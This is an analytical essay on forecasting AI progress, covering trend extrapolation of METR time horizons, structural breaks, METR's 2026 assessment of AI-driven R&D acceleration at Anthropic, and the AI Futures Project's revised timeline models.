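A few forecasts made several years ahead can already be checked. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, which he later reviewed in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The story described "bureaucracies" of AI programs working together, much like the software that now turns language models into agents. Other events in it never happened. Kokotajlo values concrete stories because people arguing in abstractions often talk past each other. But people returned to this story partly because so much of it held up, and forgotten forecasts don't get the same attention. A fair test would start with everyone who made such a forecast in 2021.

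The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, about eight years after the participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A reader who trusted the two groups equally beforehand should favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one if he hasn't.

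## Whether a fixed trend can follow a changing field

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, extending the current trend worked at least as well as the judgment of individual participants. But the questions scored so far covered periods of less than three years, and many concerned quantities that change slowly. An AI timeline may have to stay accurate for a decade while the field's leading companies, training methods and research tools keep changing.

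### What a static trend model assumes

A static trend model is a curve with a fixed form and fixed parameters, which a forecaster fits to past data and extends by date. For time horizons it is usually

log₂ *h*(*t*) = *a* + *t*/*d*

Here *h* is the horizon, *t* is the number of months since the starting date, *a* is the logarithm of the horizon on that date, and *d* is the doubling time. The forecaster estimates *a* and *d* once, and after that only *t* changes.

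Of course, AI doesn't improve just because time passes. The date stands in for what companies do in the meantime, such as buying computing power, finding better algorithms, collecting data, hiring researchers and using AI to help with the research. Suppose that input *i* grows by *g*ᵢ doublings a month, and that each doubling of it adds *w*ᵢ doublings to the horizon. Then

1/*d* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

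The trend is straight as long as this sum stays the same. The inputs needn't each grow steadily, because faster progress in algorithms can make up for slower growth in computing power, though nothing in the model guarantees that it will.

In an invented example, computing power and algorithms each add 0.1 doublings a month, so the horizon doubles every five months. Then algorithms start to improve twice as fast, which raises the total to 0.3 and cuts the doubling time to 3.3 months. A year later, a chip shortage stops the growth in computing power, and the doubling time returns to five months. All progress now depends on algorithms, but someone who looked only at the horizon would think the field had returned to normal.

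### How companies and methods bend the line

A new company can change the overall trend even if no company's own growth rate changes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

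Suppose one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second, 6.6-fold in the third and 8.2-fold in the fourth. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it has most of the revenue and can no longer gain much by taking customers from OpenAI.

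METR's graph follows the best system rather than a total, so it would bend more sharply. If the leading company has an eight-hour horizon that doubles every seven months, and a rival has a two-hour horizon that doubles every four, the rival takes the lead after about 19 months. The doubling time of the best system then drops immediately from seven months to four.

Changes in training method are harder to see from outside. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, became standard during 2025. Leading systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% that year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that such improvements had come largely without larger training runs. A forecast based on the size of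 training runs would therefore have missed much of the improvement.

OpenAI has since published figures that support this. They measure how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The figures may understate the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces and had little test data. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the trend is an artefact of measurement. If the trend is roughly right, though, the main source of progress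 has changed twice since 2023.

### Lucas's critique of policy models

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known argument against relying on past relationships. Governments at the time predicted the effects of new policies with statistical models fitted to past data. Lucas objected that the numbers in these models partly reflected how people had chosen to behave under the old policies. A new policy would give people reasons to behave differently, so the numbers would change.

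The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Unemployment had often fallen when inflation rose, so a government might accept permanently higher inflation in return for more jobs. But employers had hired more people partly because wages lagged behind an unexpected rise in prices. Once everyone expects the higher inflation, workers ask for higher wages to match, employers lose that reason to hire, and unemployment goes back up.

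AI companies could make a forecast wrong by changing how they train their models. OpenAI hopes that companies will agree to common limits based on its pretraining measure. Suppose they did, and a forecaster used the past relationship between pretraining and ability to predict that AI would level off. The companies would then have a strong reason to move researchers and computing power to later stages of training, which the limits wouldn't cover. Ability would keep rising, and the past relationship would no longer hold.

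The critique also applies to a general slowdown. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). A trend fitted to years when companies raced one another can't show how fast they would improve their models under an agreement to slow down.

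Lucas criticized the use of econometric models to compare policies. He accepted that they could forecast well over short periods, which he considered a separate matter. If policy stays the same, his argument gives no reason to reject a time-horizon forecast for next spring. It also doesn't cover the discovery of reasoning training, which changed the trend without any change of policy. The discovery was a more ordinary structural break, in which the process that generates the data changes and the old parameters stop working.

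Lucas's remedy also fits AI less well than economics. He wanted models built on things that a policy wouldn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, but in AI the technology itself keeps changing. A structural model, which forecasts progress from its causes, can represent a cap on computing power better than a trend line can, but its forecasts still depend on assumptions about how much each cause will contribute.

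### How far the doubling time has moved

In January 2026, METR reported that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since the record began in 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. The figure since 2019 combines old and new results, because METR hadn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its new tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

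These numbers don't show a steady acceleration, because the November rate is slower than the January rate for the period since 2024. Part of the change since 2023 also came from METR's new task set. On the old tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run average. The new tasks moved the interval to 107 to 161 days, entirely below that average.

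The scale could also produce a bend in the trend by itself. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A system that improved at a steady rate could therefore pass through that range quickly and then seem to slow down.

The table shows how much the choice of rate matters by extending two figures to November 2026. The first is the best models' horizon of about one hour in March 2025, extended by 20 months. The second is METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, extended by a year.

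| Doubling time | When METR published it | Forecast from March 2025 | Forecast from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | March 2025 | 7 hours | 17.5 hours |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | January 2026 | 25 hours | 37 hours |
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | January 2026 | 117 hours | 93 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 | 47 hours | 54 hours |

METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Extrapolating from March 2025 at the rate since 2023 gives almost exactly that figure, but nobody had that rate in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported a doubling every seven months and added that progress might have sped up in 2024. As in the earlier back-test, only a forecaster who allowed for that speed-up would have come close.

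By January 2026 forecasters had more recent data, but extrapolating from the most recent data gave the worst forecast. The long-run rate gave 17.5 hours for November, which was too low by a factor of 1.5. Cotra calculated a similar figure at the time, somewhat under 20 hours for December. The rate since 2024 gave 93 hours for November, which was too high by a factor of 3.4. This isn't a clean test, because METR changed its tasks again before November and the new ones seem to give shorter horizons. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the latest rate is the best one.

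The same uncertainty affects forecasts from today. Going from 27 hours to 167 hours, a working month, takes 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, that is about 9.5 months, which gives the September 2027 date mentioned earlier. If each takes seven months, it is about 18 months, or late spring 2028. The gap between the two forecasts grows with the number of doublings remaining, and is about 21 months for a working year of 2,000 hours.

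Forecasters also revise these dates by changing the starting point. Someone who extended the seven-month trend from one hour in March 2025 would have expected a 167-hour horizon in mid-2029. Keeping the same rate but starting again from 27 hours brings the date forward by 13 months. A forecaster can therefore report an earlier date without changing their estimate of the speed of progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

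The strongest evidence that AI is changing its own rate of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

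METR's overall judgment is more cautious than this interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the truth were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

Outsiders could easily have missed the change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which did not include the newest of these models, was 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the only change of pace was a single jump with Claude Mythos.

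METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't account for how long it has lasted. If the 80% refers to the extra progress, AI supplies 0.72 of the additional 0.9 in a 1.9-fold speed-up, and without AI Anthropic would be going 1.18 times as fast as before. If the true speed-up is only 1.3-fold, AI adds 0.24.

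Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, according to KSL. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret the removed evidence.

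METR's judgment deserves some trust because it accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, and because its team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. The speed-up itself is fairly well supported. A forecaster who needs the share of it due to AI should use a wide range with a midpoint no higher than 80%.

The figure of 1.9 is a ratio, so it depends on the earlier rate as much as on the recent one. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 30% higher, the speed-up would shrink from 1.9 to about 1.5. The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, so an average over the year could be too low.

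Anthropic is also only one company. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows its best models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover overlapping periods and different sets of models, but the difference of only 17% is a reason not to apply Anthropic's ratio to the whole field.

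Time horizons are another reason for caution. In METR's January data, they had doubled about every three months since 2024. If progress across the field had since become 1.9 times as fast, they should now be doubling about every month and a half. The November figure for public models is 3.6 months. The unreleased models, the new tasks or a slower pace at other companies might explain the difference. Until someone knows which, a forecaster shouldn't multiply the public trend by 1.9.

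### Why a faster trend may not stay straight

A forecaster might respond to a break by measuring the new slope and extending it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a reason this could fail. She starts by asking how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall rate of progress.

Progress in her model comes from training computation and from better algorithms, which make each unit of computation go further. Let *c* be the growth rate of computation and *m* the growth rate from algorithms. If *c* stays the same while the total doubles, algorithms have to improve *k* times as fast, where

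*c* + *km* = 2(*c* + *m*), so *k* = 2 + *c*/*m*

*k* is 2.5 if computation contributes half as much as algorithms, and 3 if the two contribute equally. These values match Cotra's range of roughly 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up.

Researchers also need computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so output is proportional to the square root of each. Labour then has to become four to nine times as productive to get two to three times the output from the same experiments. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about tenfold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold in informal polls, but that METR considers those answers very weak evidence.

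Her factor of ten depends on assumed weights and could be far off. The point about easy ideas matters more for trend lines. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more every month just to keep progress at its new speed. The line stays straight at the new slope only if AI's help grows at exactly the rate needed. If the help grows faster, the line curves upwards, and if it grows more slowly, the line bends back towards the old slope. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence arrives within a year, though she calls this simple extrapolation naive.

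The work that people still do may limit how much AI speeds up AI research for a while. Researchers at OpenAI still think they are better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, and most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But the agents' working time there has grown quickly, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. It was close to zero for most of the period METR's long-run trend is based on, so the trend contains almost no information about the effect of the agents' work.

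### The case for keeping the line

Even so, the long-run trend has continued through changes that should have broken it. METR's original trend line starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which could do little more than continue a text, and runs through chatbots to the first reasoning models. If OpenAI's pretraining figures are right, part of that line covers years in which the main source of earlier progress had stalled. ErnestScribbler also found in the reanalysis that the doubling time hardly depends on how one treats the uncertainty in human completion times.

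A plausible reason for this regularity is that companies put money and people into whatever currently improves their models most. When one method stops producing gains, they move to another, so overall progress can be smooth even while progress from each method speeds up and stalls. Forecasters who predict a slowdown because one method is reaching its limits often ignore the search for a replacement.

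Moore's law is the most famous precedent. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that it held for more than 50 years. Over that time, chipmakers repeatedly replaced their materials, designs and manufacturing methods. They also used the law to plan their research, which helped keep it true.

Growth under Moore's law stayed exponential, but the doubling time changed. Gordon Moore first described a doubling every year in 1965, and in 1975 he revised it to every two years. Someone who had extended the original rate to 2015 would have expected 50 doublings. Ten years at the first rate and forty at the second give only 30, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of about a million.

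Forecasting competitions offer broader evidence. Since the 1980s the statistician Spyros Makridakis has run contests that test forecasting methods on many real series, such as sales and production figures, with the later part of each series hidden. He and Michèle Hibon reported in 2000 that in the third contest, which tested 24 methods on 3,003 series, complicated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. Combinations of methods did well in later contests, and machine learning won the fifth, which used Walmart's sales.

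Many people cite this record in favour of trend lines, but the simple methods that did well were mostly not static. A common one is exponential smoothing, which revises the growth rate after each new observation:

new rate = *β* × latest growth + (1 − *β*) × old rate

Suppose the old rate is one doubling in seven months, the latest rate is one doubling in 3.6 months, and *β* is 0.3. The estimated doubling time falls to 5.5 months after the first observation and to 4.7 after the second. One successful variant, the damped trend, also makes growth fade as the forecast goes further ahead, because straight lines tend to overshoot. The contests therefore support simple rules that are updated with new data. But the contests tested forecasts at most six years ahead for yearly data and 18 months ahead for monthly data, so they are little help with a forecast for 2040.

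A trend line is a good forecast for the next year and a useful check on forecasts that differ from it. It is less reliable over longer periods because it doesn't account for limits on whatever drives the trend. Companies can't keep increasing their spending on computation several-fold a year once that spending becomes a sizeable part of the whole economy. The trend line doesn't show when that will happen, or whether AI-assisted research will arrive first and make up for the slower growth in spending.

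### An S-curve with a turning point in June 2025

Some critics think the mistake is to expect exponential growth at all. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its turning point had already passed, in June 2025. A logistic S-curve has the form

*h*(*t*) = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

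Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the turning point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth starts to slow.

Later data fit this forecast badly. In METR's January figures, o3 (released in April 2025) had a horizon of 121 minutes, and GPT-5 (released that August) had a horizon of 214 minutes. If the curve passed between these values in June, its ceiling was between four and seven hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was still within that range at the end of the year. The figure of 27 hours in November 2026 is about four times the top of that range, and the change of tasks probably lowered it.

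A gentler S-curve, in which the logarithm of the horizon rather than the horizon itself follows the curve, is harder to rule out. Its ceiling can be far higher, and its turning point means only that doublings begin to take longer. In January, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 88.6 days (about 2.9 months) since 2024. The rise from 320 minutes to 27 hours over the following year implies a doubling about every five months, and METR's November estimate is 3.6 months. Both are slower than the January estimate, but the figures come from two different task sets, so nobody can tell whether doublings slowed.

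The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about where it will end. Long before the turning point, the formula is almost the same as

*h*(*t*) ≈ *K*e^(−*rt*₀) × e^(*rt*)

In the early part of the curve, the ceiling *K* and the turning point *t*₀ appear only in the combination *K*e^(−*rt*₀), so doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point one doubling time later leaves that part unchanged. With a four-month doubling time, a ceiling of 10 hours and a turning point in June would fit the early data about as well as a ceiling of 20 hours and a turning point in October. Only the later data points can distinguish these two curves, and METR measures those least precisely.

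Ge and his co-authors said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make their own forecast. Their curve failed, but exponential forecasts may still be fragile. Their other proposal, a model in which base ability and reasoning ability each follow a separate S-curve, seems more useful. It explains how overall progress can continue while one of these abilities improves more slowly. It also raises the question of whether a third source, such as AI-assisted research, will start driving progress before the gains from reasoning training run out.

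### Testing for a break

A forecaster can follow a changing trend by using a rolling window, which means estimating the doubling time from, say, the last two years of data and dropping the oldest results as new ones come in. The window has to be long enough to average out the noise but short enough that old results don't hide a recent change in the trend.

Suppose the doubling time suddenly drops from 7 months to 3.6. A year later, a trend fitted to the past two years will give an estimate of about 4.8 months, because half of that period came before the change. A trend fitted to only the past year will give 3.6 months.

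A one-year window gives a much noisier estimate than a two-year window. Suppose companies release a record-setting model every three months, horizons double every four months, and measurement error typically moves each result by half a doubling. The estimated doubling time will usually fall between 3.4 and 4.8 months with two years of data, and between 2.8 and 6.9 months with one. A forecaster using the shorter window could see the estimate jump from seven months to three and back even though the underlying trend hadn't changed.

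The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks whether two periods need separate lines. The forecaster fits one line to all the data, then one line to each period, and adds up the squared errors in each case. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

*F* = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂)/*k*] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2*k*)]

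*S* is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums around the separate lines. The two periods contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ models, and each line has *k* parameters (2 for a straight line). A large *F* is evidence of a break.

In an invented case with six models in each period, *S* is 2.7, *S*₁ is 0.8 and *S*₂ is 0.7, so *F* = (1.2/2)/(1.5/8) = 3.2. With so few models, *F* has to exceed 4.5 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the test does not detect a break, even though separate lines cut the squared errors by almost half. With twice as many models and the same pattern of errors, the break is the same size, but all three sums double and *F* becomes (2.4/2)/(3.0/20) = 8.0, well above the threshold, which has fallen to 3.5.

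METR's January data are closer to the smaller case, since only 11 of the models in them were the best available when they came out. The test also assumes that the errors are independent and about equally large. But the models all attempt the same tasks, so their errors are related. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is also proportionally far wider than those for earlier models. Taken literally, it allows anything from no progress since Claude Opus 4.5 to more than three and a half doublings in two and a half months.

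Choosing the date after looking at the graph makes a false alarm more likely. The ordinary Chow test assumes that the forecaster had a reason to suspect a particular date, such as the release of the first reasoning model. Someone who tries every date in the middle 70% of a long record and picks the one with the sharpest break needs an *F* of about 5.9 instead of 3.0. Similarly, if METR's researchers chose October 2025 for their finding at Anthropic because the line bends there, the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is somewhat too narrow.

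A test may find no break because it has too little data. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark for which Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Reasoning training may have done little for that kind of task, which companies hadn't focused on. Or the pace may have changed, but a year of earlier results was too short to reveal it.

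## Revising a forecast when the evidence changes

A forecaster who waits for enough data to prove that a trend has broken may wait until the forecast is no longer useful. The alternative is a structural model, which has a separate input for each cause of AI progress. If computing power starts to grow more slowly, the forecaster can lower that input and see how far the forecast date moves. But someone has to estimate every input, many of them from hardly any data.

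The AI Futures Project has published a structural model and revised it repeatedly. Its forecast dates moved later by years during 2025, then during 2026 returned to where they had started.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 the group published its AI 2027 scenario, along with a model of when the leading AI company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. AI progress in the scenario was faster than most of the scenario's authors expected, and one of them suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

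The simpler version of the model projected METR's time horizons at 80% success forward from 15 minutes in 2025, doubling them every 4.5 months. Eli Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic assumed 1.5 months. The model then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research. Repeating the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges gave a probability for each date.

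Both forecasters gave roughly a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, how little this curve depends on the data. The table shows the effect, with a working month counted as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. It leaves out AI's help with research.

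| Start and threshold | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but on the curve with shrinking doubling times, the difference moves the arrival date by only eight months. When a Reddit user ran the group's code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

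titotal also fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's eleven data points. Both matched the data closely. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

The group preferred a more complicated version of its model, which started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems. The write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the code never used it and instead used a range of dates entered by each forecaster. Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges, although one range peaked well before the dates the curve gave.

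Finally, titotal ran the model backwards. The model implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI over that period was 3 to 30%.

Lifland and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They blamed the backwards result largely on a bug, and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. That fix, the other changes the two critics prompted, and a few of the group's own shifted the median under Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

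They still defended the assumption that each doubling would take less time than the last, however, and said they should have given it more weight. An AI much more capable than people would beat them at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which steady doublings could never reach. They also argued that very long tasks mostly need the same planning skills, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. But they had conceded in the original write-up that METR grades AI on how often it succeeds, not on whether it beats people, so even a superhuman system might have a finite horizon. titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean doing tasks that would take a person infinite time.

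Even if right, the defence supports only the view that doubling times will get shorter at some point. It doesn't justify having them start to shrink in 2025, or the 10% figure that sets the 45-month limit. Lifland also replied that people have to plan for AI anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair reason to build the model, but a probability that fell from 55% to 30% after outsiders checked the work should not have had much influence on anyone's plans.

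### The December 2025 model

The group replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced new milestones, which the group has used in its forecasts since.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
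| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The new model still used METR's trend to estimate when AI would automate coding, but the trend could now slow as growth in computing power and staff slowed, or speed up as AI helped more with research. The model then estimated how long AI would take to match the best researchers in *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the final stage, AI did all the research, and the model calculated whether each improvement came faster than the one before.

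With every input at its median, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one predicted December 2031. About two years of the delay came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would help with research before that point. The old model did not account for improvements getting harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early systems. New values for other inputs, mostly about time horizons, added a year. Slower growth in computing power and staff added another year, and accounting for the computing power researchers need for experiments added one more.

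Most of this delay therefore came from rethinking the model. The group acknowledges in the post that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa built a version with eight, which is small enough to show how a structural model works.

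Let *f* be the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that AI does these tasks so quickly that only the rest take up people's time. If *L* is the amount of human labour, each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − *f*). Research output also depends on computing power *C*:

output = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*

The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and computing power matter. Output raises the efficiency of algorithms, *S*, at a rate of output × *S*^(1 − *β*), where a higher *β* means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. Better algorithms and more computing power together let AI do more of the work:

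*f* = 1/(1 + (*E*/(*C* × *S*))^*v*)

*E* is the value of *C* × *S* at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* measures how readily further gains turn into automation.

If *v* is 0.4, which is within Kwa's range, *C* × *S* has to grow about 12-fold for AI to go from half the tasks to 73%, and about 100,000-fold to reach 99%. Kwa estimates that in January 2026 computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, or 13-fold together. At that rate, going from half to 99% would take about four and a half years. His median date for 99% is later, in 2032, partly because he expects computing power to grow more slowly after 2029.

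Automation speeds up research much less than it increases the labour available for each remaining task. Raising the share of automated tasks from 50% to 99% gives each remaining one 50 times as much human labour. But if *α*, the exponent on labour, is 0.2, research output rises only 2.2-fold, because experiments still need computing power.

Kwa left out time horizons because he found that a single parameter of the larger model, which sets how quickly doublings get shorter, could move the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. No input to his own model has nearly as much influence. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

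He also takes his model's similar results as a sign that the larger model's conclusions don't depend much on its complications. The similarity is only modest support, since his inputs are educated guesses partly drawn from other timeline models. He cannot back-test his model, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### Three revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its dates in April, August and November. The table gives the April and August medians for an Automated Coder, but the November forecast was for a harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher.

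| Published | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | New model of AI's help with research |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, lower threshold |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speed-up and revenue |
| November 2026 | Researcher likely in 2027 | Researcher likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

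In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's new task set and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the threshold by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so perhaps a third of his revision came from a judgement about what the measurements meant.

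By August the group had decided that time horizons were a poor basis for the date, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other methods, one that extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue and one that extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up that company's programmers.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains the uplift method with three numbers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method extends uplift minus 1, which he thought was doubling every five months. It has to rise from 1 to 19:

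5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date because uplift grows faster and faster in it.

The result depends heavily on current uplift, for which the evidence is poor. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a METR experiment, as roughly a lower bound, and that figure gives a date in spring 2030. The average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff was 4, which gives September 2027.

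Kokotajlo found it striking that estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the update admits that its authors may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling on his inputs for it.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. It put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, depending on the author. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the researcher milestone sooner than the others did, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

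Their main reason was METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. They calculated from it that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4%.

They then used several methods to get new dates. In one, they ran the existing model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's finding. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

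Filtering the runs is a standard way to learn from data, but it assumes that the model is right and only its inputs were wrong. A result to which the model assigned such a low probability is also evidence against the model. If a rival model had given the same result a 20% chance, a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the rival by at least five to one. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

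Filtering on 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. If the overall speed-up were only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the August model might not have been wrong. The other methods provide little independent support, because several of them also extend Anthropic's figures.

### What the LEAP panel changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel allows a cleaner comparison over time because it can put the same question to the same people twice. It did so in spring 2026, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported in June. The question was about how much AI would affect society by 2040, not about when AGI would arrive.

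Panelists used a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

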